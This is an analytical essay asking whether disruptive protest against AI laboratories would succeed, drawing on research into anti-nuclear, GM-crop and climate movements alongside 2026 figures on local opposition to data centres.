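A protester who pleads necessity has to give the court some reason to expect that breaking the law would work. Social scientists have looked for evidence of this by comparing countries, tracking protest and policy over many years, and testing how the public reacts. Their studies of nuclear power suggest that the size of a movement matters less than whether politicians are divided and whether courts or agencies can delay a project. In studies of public opinion, disruptive groups tend to make themselves unpopular but may help more moderate groups. None of these studies isolates the effect of law-breaking on a technology.

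### Nuclear protest in four countries

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Herbert Kitschelt, 1986) compares the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. They faced much the same alliance of companies and officials in all four countries, so Kitschelt looked to political institutions to explain why their results differed. He considered how easily newcomers could get a hearing from parties, parliaments and ministries, and how well each state could carry out a policy once it had adopted one, which is easier with a strong central government and weak courts.

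Kitschelt classed Sweden and the United States as open to newcomers, and France and West Germany as closed. He rated Sweden and France as good at carrying out policy, and the other two as bad at it. Opponents of nuclear power in Sweden and the United States mostly worked through parties, hearings and lawsuits. In France and West Germany, where the main parties shut them out, they turned more often to confrontation.

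Confrontation had different results in France and West Germany. The French state kept building, whereas West German courts and regional governments could hold up a reactor for years even when national leaders wanted it. American opponents also caused long delays without reversing national policy. Sweden held a referendum in 1980 and then promised to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but later governments dropped the promise. On this account, the occupiers of Wyhl had an advantage over the marchers at Creys-Malville because West German institutions could delay a project.

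Kitschelt also considered whether countries with weak energy companies protect their nuclear programmes more firmly. This fits France and the United States, but not West Germany and Sweden, which also had fairly weak energy industries yet retreated from their plans. He warned against giving the courts too much credit. No American or German appeals court had by then permanently revoked a reactor's licence, though German judges later did so at Mülheim-Kärlich on the Rhine.

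The comparison's main weakness is its small size. Kitschelt had only one country for each of the four combinations of his two traits, so anything else peculiar to France, such as its large state-owned electricity company, could explain the French result just as well.

### Eighteen countries

Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, extended the comparison to 18 industrial democracies in the years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. For each country, he calculated the share of planned reactors that opponents had prevented. If a government planned ten reactors and six were running, the score was 40%. This is a better measure of a movement's success than the share of electricity a country gets from nuclear power. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada only 12%, but Kolb judges the Swiss movement far more successful because Switzerland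 had planned to build much more.

Kolb scored each movement's strength by its local resistance and its mass protests, and found no significant correlation between strength and success. France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States had very strong movements that achieved little or only moderate success. The movements in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway were only moderately strong, but none of these countries built a nuclear power station.

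Success was most closely associated with open disagreement among politicians. It was also more common where the public opposed nuclear power and where the movement began before the country had any reactors. Political institutions made a significant difference only after Kolb removed the four countries without reactors from the sample. He attributes this to the money already spent. A government that has built nothing can drop its plans at little cost when voters object, whereas one that already has several reactors rarely changes its mind. Opponents there have to obstruct individual projects, which requires courts and regional governments with real power.

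Kolb and Kitschelt agree less about openness than they seem to. Kolb's index of openness includes federalism and strong courts, so it ranks West Germany among the most open countries. Kitschelt called West Germany closed and treated its strong courts as a limit on what the state could carry out, so the two describe the same German advantage under different names.

Kolb also found no meaningful relationship between a country's dependence on imported energy and the success of its anti-nuclear movement. This goes against a common explanation. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, for example, argues that countries with their own oil or gas planned small nuclear programmes and listened more to critics. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter on Western Europe, supports his broader conclusion that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change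 policy.

However, his method has a serious flaw: it counts nearly every reactor that a country planned but did not build as one that the movement prevented, including those that companies dropped because demand for electricity had slowed. The four countries that never built reactors were also small and had both hostile publics and divided politicians, so 18 cases cannot show which of these explanations mattered most.

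### When disruption moved a government

The most successful movements in Kolb's sample hardly used disruption. In Denmark, the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from opinion polls in August 1976 how many people opposed nuclear power and said he would introduce it only with broad public support. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended an anti-nuclear festival near the site of a proposed nuclear plant in 1978. The main opposition party withdrew its support for nuclear power in May 1980, and the government postponed the plant the same month.

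People are more likely to occupy a site when politicians have already refused to listen, so a simple comparison makes disruption look less effective than it is and can't show that disruption causes failure. Kolb tried to avoid this problem by comparing France and West Germany, because opponents in both countries used disruption on a large scale against governments that wanted to build nuclear plants.

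The French movement brought 40,000 to 60,000 people to Creys-Malville in 1977. After the violence there, it lost much of its credibility and mass support, and the government did not change its plans. In West Germany, the violence at Brokdorf also damaged the movement, but the violence put nuclear power at the top of the national agenda and helped to split the two governing parties. The government adopted a more cautious energy programme in December 1977, and it issued no construction licences for new reactors between July 1977 and July 1982. The protesters did not stop the Brokdorf reactor, but if Kolb is right, they helped to stop reactors elsewhere.

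Some of Kolb's evidence does not support this. He lists a stricter nuclear safety law among the effects of the wave of protest, but parliament passed it in August 1976, before the battles at Brokdorf. Courts were also halting several projects at the time, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Kolb thinks disruption works only when politicians are divided and afraid of losing votes. This is plausible but hard to test, because disruption may itself divide politicians.

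### Twenty years of American protest

In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) counted anti-nuclear protests in the United States from 1975 to 1995 using the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times. He then checked whether years with more protest were followed by slower growth in nuclear power's share of electricity or by fewer construction permits.

Protest was not reliably linked to less nuclear power. Its correlation with nuclear power's share of electricity was −0.31, and its correlation with permits was −0.08, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. With only about 20 years of data, neither figure differs clearly from zero. Protest also did not predict a rise in public opposition to new reactors.

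Giugni found three results in the protesters' favour, all for nuclear power's share of electricity. When he combined protest with public opposition, the relationship was −0.49, which suggests that protest works when the public agrees with it. When he added political allies, it was −0.49 using Democratic seats in Congress and −0.44 using politicians' anti-nuclear statements. But all three measures use the same figures for protest and opinion, so they are not independent evidence. He had only 16 years of data for them, and they passed only a lenient threshold of statistical significance, which chance alone would pass 10% of the time. He ran 20 tests involving nuclear power, so about two should have passed even if nothing had any effect. Five did, but the other two linked public opposition and Democratic strength in Congress to more construction permits, not fewer. He also left out other influences,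 such as demand for electricity, and says that readers should treat the findings with caution. His earlier book, *Social protest and policy change*, also covers Italy and Switzerland, and reports combined effects of protest, allies and public opinion for movements whose demands do not threaten those in power too seriously.

The lack of a direct effect is weak evidence too. Reactors take many years to build, so the 1977 occupation of Seabrook could not have changed how much nuclear electricity Americans used in 1978. The number of permits is not very informative either, because regulators issued hardly any after the 1970s. Most of the victories opponents claim were delays and cancellations, which neither measure captures directly. Giugni also counted lawful demonstrations together with blockades, so his results do not isolate the effect of civil disobedience.

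### What construction costs leave room for

If protest stopped reactors by making them too expensive, the effect should appear in construction costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs nearly tripled, rising by about 23% a year. The first mass arrests at Seabrook came in 1976 and 1977, after most of this increase, so site occupations can explain very little of it. Lawsuits and public hearings had begun earlier and may explain more.

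Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost even more, with a median 2.8 times that of the earlier ones. Protesters had more opportunity to affect these reactors, but the accident also led to new safety rules. In South Korea, costs fell over time. The country had military governments for most of the 1970s and 1980s, which allowed little protest, but one state-owned company also repeatedly built similar reactors. Either could have kept costs down.

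These figures show what a plant would cost if it could be built overnight, so they leave out interest. That makes them useful for comparing engineering, but they omit much of the cost of delay, such as the interest that builds up while a finished plant waits for its licence.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that more than half of the rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. Safety regulations accounted for only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings.

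Protest may still have had an indirect effect, by pushing regulators to change the rules while plants were under construction. Each change could leave workers waiting while engineers redrew the plans. But the study didn't measure protest, so it doesn't show how often this happened. Kolb cites a German estimate that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without court delays and changing safety requirements. Even if this estimate is right, it measures the effect of decisions by judges and regulators, which occupations only partly influenced.

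### How people react to extreme tactics

Experiments can isolate the effect of a tactic because researchers decide at random who reads about it. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff assigned participants to read about activists, such as animal rights campaigners, who either protested moderately or did something more extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. People who read about the extreme version supported the movement less, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and so felt they had less in common with the protesters.

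A commenter on the forum post *Don't associate AI safety with activism* cites these experiments as a reason for caution. They are good evidence about first impressions, particularly since the researchers published their plans for three of them in advance. But participants gave their opinions soon after reading a short text, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last for months.

The experiments also gave both kinds of protest equal attention, which reporters do not. The sociologist Dana Fisher told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that a march against fossil fuels in New York produced only a couple of news stories, although organisers claimed that 75,000 people had joined. The next day a couple of hundred people blocked the Federal Reserve there, police arrested about a hundred of them, and the news was "all over the place". A tactic that puts off some of the people who hear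 about it may still win more supporters than a march that few people hear about.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the radical flank effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two experiments, 2,772 participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. The moderate group's behavior was the same in every version, but it seemed more reasonable to participants when the other group used radical tactics.

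Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil's week of protests on the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The study had no control group because everyone in the country could have heard about the protests. A United Nations climate conference also began that week and may also have raised interest in environmental groups.

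### How both results can be true

A group that blocks roads can become less popular and still help the wider movement by raising support for its more moderate allies. For example, after a blockade, support for the radical group might fall from 30% to 20% while support for a moderate group rises from 50% to 53%. The moderates' gain still may not change policy, because people can like an environmental group more without changing their minds about oil licences.

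The benefit also depends on whether the public can tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. A movement without a familiar moderate group could suffer all the harm from a blockade and gain little. Even where such a group exists, it may be hurt if people think it secretly approves of the radicals.

Surveys can also mislead when they ask people how a protest affected them. After activists threw soup at the glass covering a Van Gogh painting in 2022, the climate scientist Michael Mann commissioned an American survey on such tactics. Disruptive protests made 46% of respondents less supportive of efforts to tackle climate change, by their own account, and 13% more supportive. But people who already dislike climate policy can easily express their irritation by saying that protests made them less supportive. Katz and Hunt's survey near Seabrook had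 a similar problem.

A more reliable method is to ask people about the policy before and after a protest. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each as taken before, during and after protests at British oil sites in April 2022, though the last one took place before the protests had finished. Support for climate policies did not fall, but the surveys were too early to show an effect that took months to appear. The organisation that commissioned them specialises in studying protest.

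Disruption can also provoke politicians without changing public opinion much. Drilled reports that the British government drafted its 2022 law on policing protests explicitly in response to disruptive climate campaigns. The law gave the police more power to restrict marches and noise, which also affected lawful protesters. This loss of freedom to protest is a harm to weigh against any increase in support for moderate groups that surveys find.

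### The 3.5% rule

Some activists argue that a nonviolent movement is almost certain to win once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan to study 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth noticed that none of the campaigns had failed if their peak participation reached this level. Nearly all of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence.

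A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials to obey orders. When millions of people protest, many of them are the soldiers' relatives and neighbours, so the soldiers may refuse to shoot. A company that wants to build a reactor instead needs lenders, a licence and customers. Its lenders may not care how many people march if the licence is safe, and a small group with a strong lawsuit may worry them more than a large crowd.

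The 3.5% threshold has been neither necessary nor sufficient in disputes over technology. About 250,000 Germans, roughly 0.3% of the population, demonstrated after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and their parliament voted that summer to close every reactor. British supermarkets stopped using genetically modified ingredients without any crowds that large. In October 1983, about 550,000 people, nearly 4% of the Dutch population, protested in The Hague against cruise missiles, but their government agreed in 1985 to accept the missiles. A 1987 treaty then banned them before they arrived.

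Chenoweth has since cautioned against treating the 3.5% figure as a law. A 2011 uprising in Bahrain failed even though more than 6% of the population took part, and most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%. Crowds may also grow large partly because a campaign is already close to winning, since people are more willing to join when a government looks weak.

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, and that many probably protest about something each year. In YouGov's *Protests* (2026), a survey of 1,140 adult citizens, 10% said they had attended a protest in the past year. They did not all have the same demand, and no particular person or institution had to give in to them.

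### What is known about protests against AI

Recent polls show that many Americans already dislike AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found that 61% opposed new data centres in their area that summer, up from 49% four months earlier. Opponents of genetically modified food also targeted a product that many people disliked, and destroying crops did not visibly damage their cause. But the AI polls measured opinion of the technology and its data centres, not of protesters who block doors. Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme tactics lowered support largely regardless of participants' prior views on the issue, so AI protesters can't count on public dislike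 of AI to prevent a loss of support.

The message may matter as well as the tactic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested statements about the risks of AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Stop AI breaks the law mainly to draw attention to extinction. If the test is a good guide, the publicity from its arrests may recruit fewer people than it would if the group were protesting about jobs. A small group may accept that, because it needs a few hundred committed people more than mild agreement from millions.

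AI has not yet divided voters along party lines as much as many other issues have. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines, with 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans against new ones nearby. Nuclear power was a similar issue in West Germany in the mid-1970s, and the main parties kept it out of the 1976 election because it threatened to split their own supporters. Kolb thinks protest can work in this kind of situation, but only once some leading politicians break with their parties. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay that compares protests against AI with those against genetically modified crops, argued that AI protesters could get plenty of press coverage with small numbers but lacked political allies.

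## How far AI laboratories resemble the earlier targets

AI laboratories lack some of the features that made reactors and modified crops vulnerable to protest. Protesters can block a company's office without stopping its computers, and the United States does not require a licence to train a model as it does to run a reactor. The data centres where companies train and run their models are much more like reactor sites. In 2026 local opponents stopped or delayed dozens of them, apparently mostly by persuading councils and state governments rather than by breaking the law.

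The table compares AI laboratories with the earlier targets on eight features that affected those campaigns.

| Feature | Reactors | Modified crops | Cruise missiles | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site where delay costs money | Yes, above all near completion | Trial plots, usually cheap to replant | A base, but no lender to worry | Data centres yes, offices hardly |
| Veto point | Licences, courts, evacuation plans | European votes, supermarkets | National parliaments, rarely used | Few for training, many for data centres |
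| Customers who can leave | Hardly any | Shoppers and supermarkets | None | Yes, but usually to a rival |
| Allies in office | Some states and counties, later the German Greens | Several European governments | Few with power to act | Many on data centres, few on training |
| Trigger event | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Mad cow disease | No accident, but fear of the deployment | The attack on Hugging Face |
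| Rivalry between states | Weak | Mostly about trade | Decisive | Strong |
| Benefits users already feel | Electricity, also available from other sources | Almost none for shoppers | None in daily life | Yes |
| Dissent among insiders | Rare | Rare | A few former officers | Open and fairly common |

### Office doors and building sites

The occupiers at Wyhl stood in front of the machines that were going to build the reactor, whereas a blockade at OpenAI's offices does not block the data centres where its models are trained. Engineers have to supervise a long training run and prepare the next one, so a blockade lasting weeks might delay a model a little. But many engineers could work from home, and no blockade so far seems to have lasted longer than a day.

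A data centre under construction has the weaknesses of a half-built reactor. It stands in one place, can cost billions and earns nothing until it has power, so delay adds interest much as it did at Seabrook. Its chips would also lose value during a delay, because manufacturers keep bringing out better ones. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which dates the start of construction from satellite images, lists some of the largest projects begun in October, including 720 megawatts in West Virginia for Anthropic and 461 megawatts in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI.

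However, an AI company that loses one data centre may be able to rent another. American developers have 58 gigawatts of capacity under construction, so even the West Virginia project is a little over 1% of the total. Specialist firms also build many of the sites, and they and their lenders may bear much of the cost of a delay. Seabrook's owners had no alternative and had to pay for the delay themselves.

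Protesters at Shoreham could also hope to influence the county, because the reactor could not open without its cooperation. Protesters at an AI laboratory have no comparable authority to influence, but a data centre needs planning permission and a great deal of electricity, and local or state officials often have a say in both.

### Data-centre disputes in 2026

In February 2026 more than 300 people tried to attend a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. They opposed a plan for a 27,000-square-foot data centre, small by the industry's standards. The council voted unanimously to ban data centres from the site and bring back the park it had originally planned there. The proposal had been public for less than two weeks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The opponents did not need a blockade because the council had the power to refuse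 the project.

Several organisations count such victories, but they differ in what they include. Data Center Watch, a research group that follows the disputes, counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that the group found 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

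Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. It found at least $260 billion worth of such cancellations between January and September, about half in the third quarter, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A third organisation, Relae, puts the third-quarter total at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Relae counted 16 cancelled projects that quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

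Relae also recorded how the 16 projects ended. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. The breakdown mentions no project stopped by an occupation or arrests. The figures can't rule out that law-breaking influenced a council or a nervous developer, but they show that opponents could often win without it.

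Lawful opposition to data centres is large. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. On one weekend in July, people held 142 protests in 42 states. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that 75% of Americans in a Heatmap poll that August said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, they had been roughly evenly split.

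More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned data centres or imposed a moratorium. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for any data centre that would draw 50 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature came within one vote of a statewide ban. Some governments now act before anyone has proposed a project, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes, so opponents no longer need to organise against each site. The governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause in nine states, which together have 41% of the country's planned capacity.

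The effect on construction is not yet clear. According to Cleanview, developers started building 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter, 28% less than in the record spring quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. In October they started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. Most of the promised pauses would affect projects that have not started, so any larger effect should appear later.

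Heatmap News reports that about half of the data centre projects that met local backlash this year were cancelled. But Cleanview notes that companies announce far more data centres than they build, so some of the cancelled projects would probably have failed without any opposition.

The neighbours complain mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, and politicians have responded. In July a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. New Hampshire had a similar argument over who should pay for the Seabrook nuclear plant, and its decision helped to bankrupt the company building it. But the largest technology companies can afford the upgrades, as they expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year. Such a law could even make data centres easier to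 build if lower bills satisfy the neighbours.

### Customers and the benefits of AI

British supermarkets could remove modified soya from a biscuit and sell much the same biscuit. A customer who gives up ChatGPT will probably use another company's chatbot, so a boycott may hurt OpenAI without reducing the use of AI. Blocking an office does not affect customers, because the data centres keep running. The nearest equivalents of the supermarkets may be large businesses that buy AI services. They could refuse to buy from any laboratory that did not meet certain safety conditions, but they would need a reason to think their own customers cared.

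Many people already find AI useful, but shoppers could not say the same of genetically modified food. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by a member of Social Change Lab before the 2026 incidents, argued that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". Polls in 2026 found that more than half of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, so that description is out of date. But people can dislike a technology and still object to losing it. A limit on future models would partly avoid this objection, because users could keep the models they have.

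### Rivalry between states

People who defend recursive self-improvement often argue that if one laboratory or country stops, another will continue. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike at Anthropic in November, replies that countries should therefore sign a treaty. Tom's Hardware reports that such treaties meet with scepticism because outsiders can't see a model being trained. Cleanview can find the buildings that house the chips on satellite images, but the images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or handling customers' requests, so training runs are harder to count than missiles were.

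*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Scholars in this field tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy, but they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. AI's economic uses make restraint more expensive. The United States and the Soviet Union could give up a class of missiles without making their civilians poorer, whereas a halt to AI would also mean giving up commercial products.

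The nuclear record also suggests when rivals will agree to limit a technology. One author in Hatz's review, Boudreaux, compares the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Boudreaux doubts that the major powers will agree on AI until they also see a common interest in restraint.

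Protesters in San Francisco have no obvious way to create that interest in Beijing. They could persuade American leaders to propose a treaty, as the European demonstrations helped to produce the zero option, but blocking an office door does nothing to make a rival government accept it. In another model that Hatz describes, closely matched competitors can increase the danger by spending more on safety, because they feel able to release immature systems sooner. Protesters who won only a larger safety budget might therefore achieve less than they hoped.

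Harrison, who in 2023 estimated how much protest had influenced several technologies, is more optimistic about protests against technologies that governments consider strategic. In Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, a movement against nuclear testing forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for 1989. The test site closed two years later. But Kazakhstan relied mainly on American help and money to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited, and Harrison puts the protesters' contribution to that decision at only 5 to 15 percentage points.

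### Harrison's estimates and what has changed since 2023

Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in what drove their development and why people wanted to restrain them. The table gives some of his estimates.

| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| More ambitious British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| European moratorium on modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
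| Reagan's softer position on nuclear weapons, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's change | 5–15 |

Harrison gives no calculation for these ranges. He spent 70 to 80 hours on genetically modified crops and surveyed six historians for a separate study, but spent only a few hours on the other cases. His figure for the European moratorium is therefore better researched than the others, but it is still a personal judgement. All his figures cover lawful advocacy as well as law-breaking.

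Harrison first defined influence as 100% minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without protest. Jobst Heitzig, a reader of the original post, pointed out that this overstates influence when the outcome was not certain even with protest. Suppose the moratorium had a 50% chance without protest and a 70% chance with it. Protest then added 20 points, but the first definition would give 50. Harrison corrected the definition but still did not estimate the two probabilities separately.

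He also chose cases in which protest might have worked, which makes success look more common than it is. Another reader suggested an opposite bias, since people may later assume that a technology protesters stopped would have failed anyway. Both biases are plausible, and it is unclear which is larger.

Several of Harrison's premises have since changed. He thought the biotechnology industry had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending in 2023, and put its spending in the United States at $140 million between 1998 and 2003. A commenter replied in February 2024 that American lobbying on technology had reached $957 million in 2023. Only part of that concerned AI, but the figure already made Harrison's comparison doubtful. Harrison also valued Anthropic at about $5 billion. At its share sale in November 2026, the company was worth about 400 times as much, so it has far more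 money to spend on politics and its investors have far more to lose from a ban.

AI has also become harder to give up. In 2023 Harrison thought it had narrower uses than fossil fuels, mainly improving products and analysing data. By 2026 companies were using AI agents for long tasks with little supervision. Jefferson Public Radio cites a forecast that data centres will use about 20% of American electricity by 2035, up from just under 6% now.

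Other changes have helped the protesters, who had few political allies in 2023. Since then, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centres, and several leading House Democrats have called for one. But most of these politicians are responding to widespread public opposition to data centres, and may not want to restrict what happens inside them. President Trump told communities opposing data centres that they "want to end up being backwards and poor", and he wants AI companies to police themselves.

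AI also had no trigger event by 2023, but the attack on Hugging Face has since provided one. Harrison had advised groups to organise before such an event so that they could use it when it came. Small blockades may help groups prepare by training people and keeping them together, as the affinity groups did before Three Mile Island. But PauseAI grew quickly after the attack while forbidding its members to break the law.

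### Dissent inside the companies

People who build AI have criticised it more openly than engineers criticised the reactors or crops they worked on. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best known example, and Formosa Deportiva reports that insiders fund several campaigns besides Pull The Plug. The companies also issue warnings. Davis reports that, before its share sale, Anthropic told regulators its technology had passed a threshold that required precautions against recursive self-improvement. Others in the industry accused the company of being disingenuous.

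Employees can interrupt work that a blockade can't. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, and within months Google said it would not renew the contract. A laboratory can replace some of the people who leave, but it can't train a model if enough of its specialists refuse.

Critics have a serious argument against blockades. A blockade mainly inconveniences employees, including those who work on safety and might privately agree with the protesters, and it may also frighten them. After Stop AI's Sam Kirchner disappeared, OpenAI's employees had reason to wonder whether the next person at the door would be nonviolent. An engineer who signs a critical letter may not want colleagues to associate her with the people who blocked the entrance.

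Some evidence suggests that direct action may not alienate insiders. Coxon resigned almost two years after the first blockades, and on the day of Anthropic's share sale he joined a crowd that included people who later sat down in front of the company's doors. The industry worker who backs Pull The Plug is paying for direct action. However, Coxon had already left his job, and the donor is anonymous, so neither example shows how employees who stay would react. A survey of laboratory staff before and after a blockade would be much better evidence. Until someone conducts one, the risk of alienating insiders is a good reason for caution, but the effect is unproven.

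### The case for blockades and the case against them

If dangerous AI is only a few years away, speed matters a great deal. The fastest victories in these disputes did not depend on law-breaking. Supermarkets gave up modified ingredients within about a year of Iceland's decision, and New Brunswick's council stopped its data centre in less than two weeks. The occupation at Wyhl delayed work immediately, but the reactor project did not formally end until 19 years later. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI, however, thinks lawful campaigning is too slow. In a 2022 video about abortion rights that Morgan quotes, he called civil resistance a way to get radical change "in the shortest time necessary".

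A better argument for disobedience is that it draws attention to a danger people would otherwise ignore. In a survey of 120 academics who study protest, respondents considered the strategic use of nonviolent disruption the most important thing about how a protest group operates. This is less informative than it sounds, because "strategic" may simply mean well planned. Respondents also thought disruption worked better for causes that already had broad support. Two thirds said it was at least quite important to have a sympathetic government, which protesters against frontier training do not have in Washington.

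Supporters also say that radical demands make smaller ones look reasonable. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group that blocked roads in London in 2019, wanted the country to reach net-zero emissions by 2025. The government set a target of 2050, and Harrison thinks the protests brought that forward by one to three years. AI protesters might similarly fail to get a ban but help to win a licensing law. They might also provoke a backlash, since the experiments found that extreme tactics reduced support for the protesters themselves.

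Critics doubt that a small movement of specialists can win this way. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement needs a broader base. It describes the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white, some with signs that few passers-by would understand. A blockade narrows participation further, because many people can't risk arrest. Opponents of data centres have done better by raising complaints that farmers, parents and members of both parties share.

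The broader data-centre movement may be a powerful ally for people who fear extinction, but it may settle for something they do not want. In a comment on Harrison's post, Mikhail Samin objected that politicians who are only trying to satisfy public concerns will not produce the rules that AI requires. The committee vote on electricity bills fits his objection, since cheaper power does not prevent an AI system from escaping control.

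A group that avoids civil disobedience can still be linked to violence, because any open forum can attract people the group doesn't control. The man police arrested over the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

Protesters could answer one of the critics' objections by moving from office doors to data-centre building sites, where a blockade would at least delay something the laboratories need. They would also find a local movement there with its own aims, much as the outside groups did after Wyhl. Residents who are about to win a council vote over noise and water may not welcome outsiders who seek arrest to protest against superintelligence.
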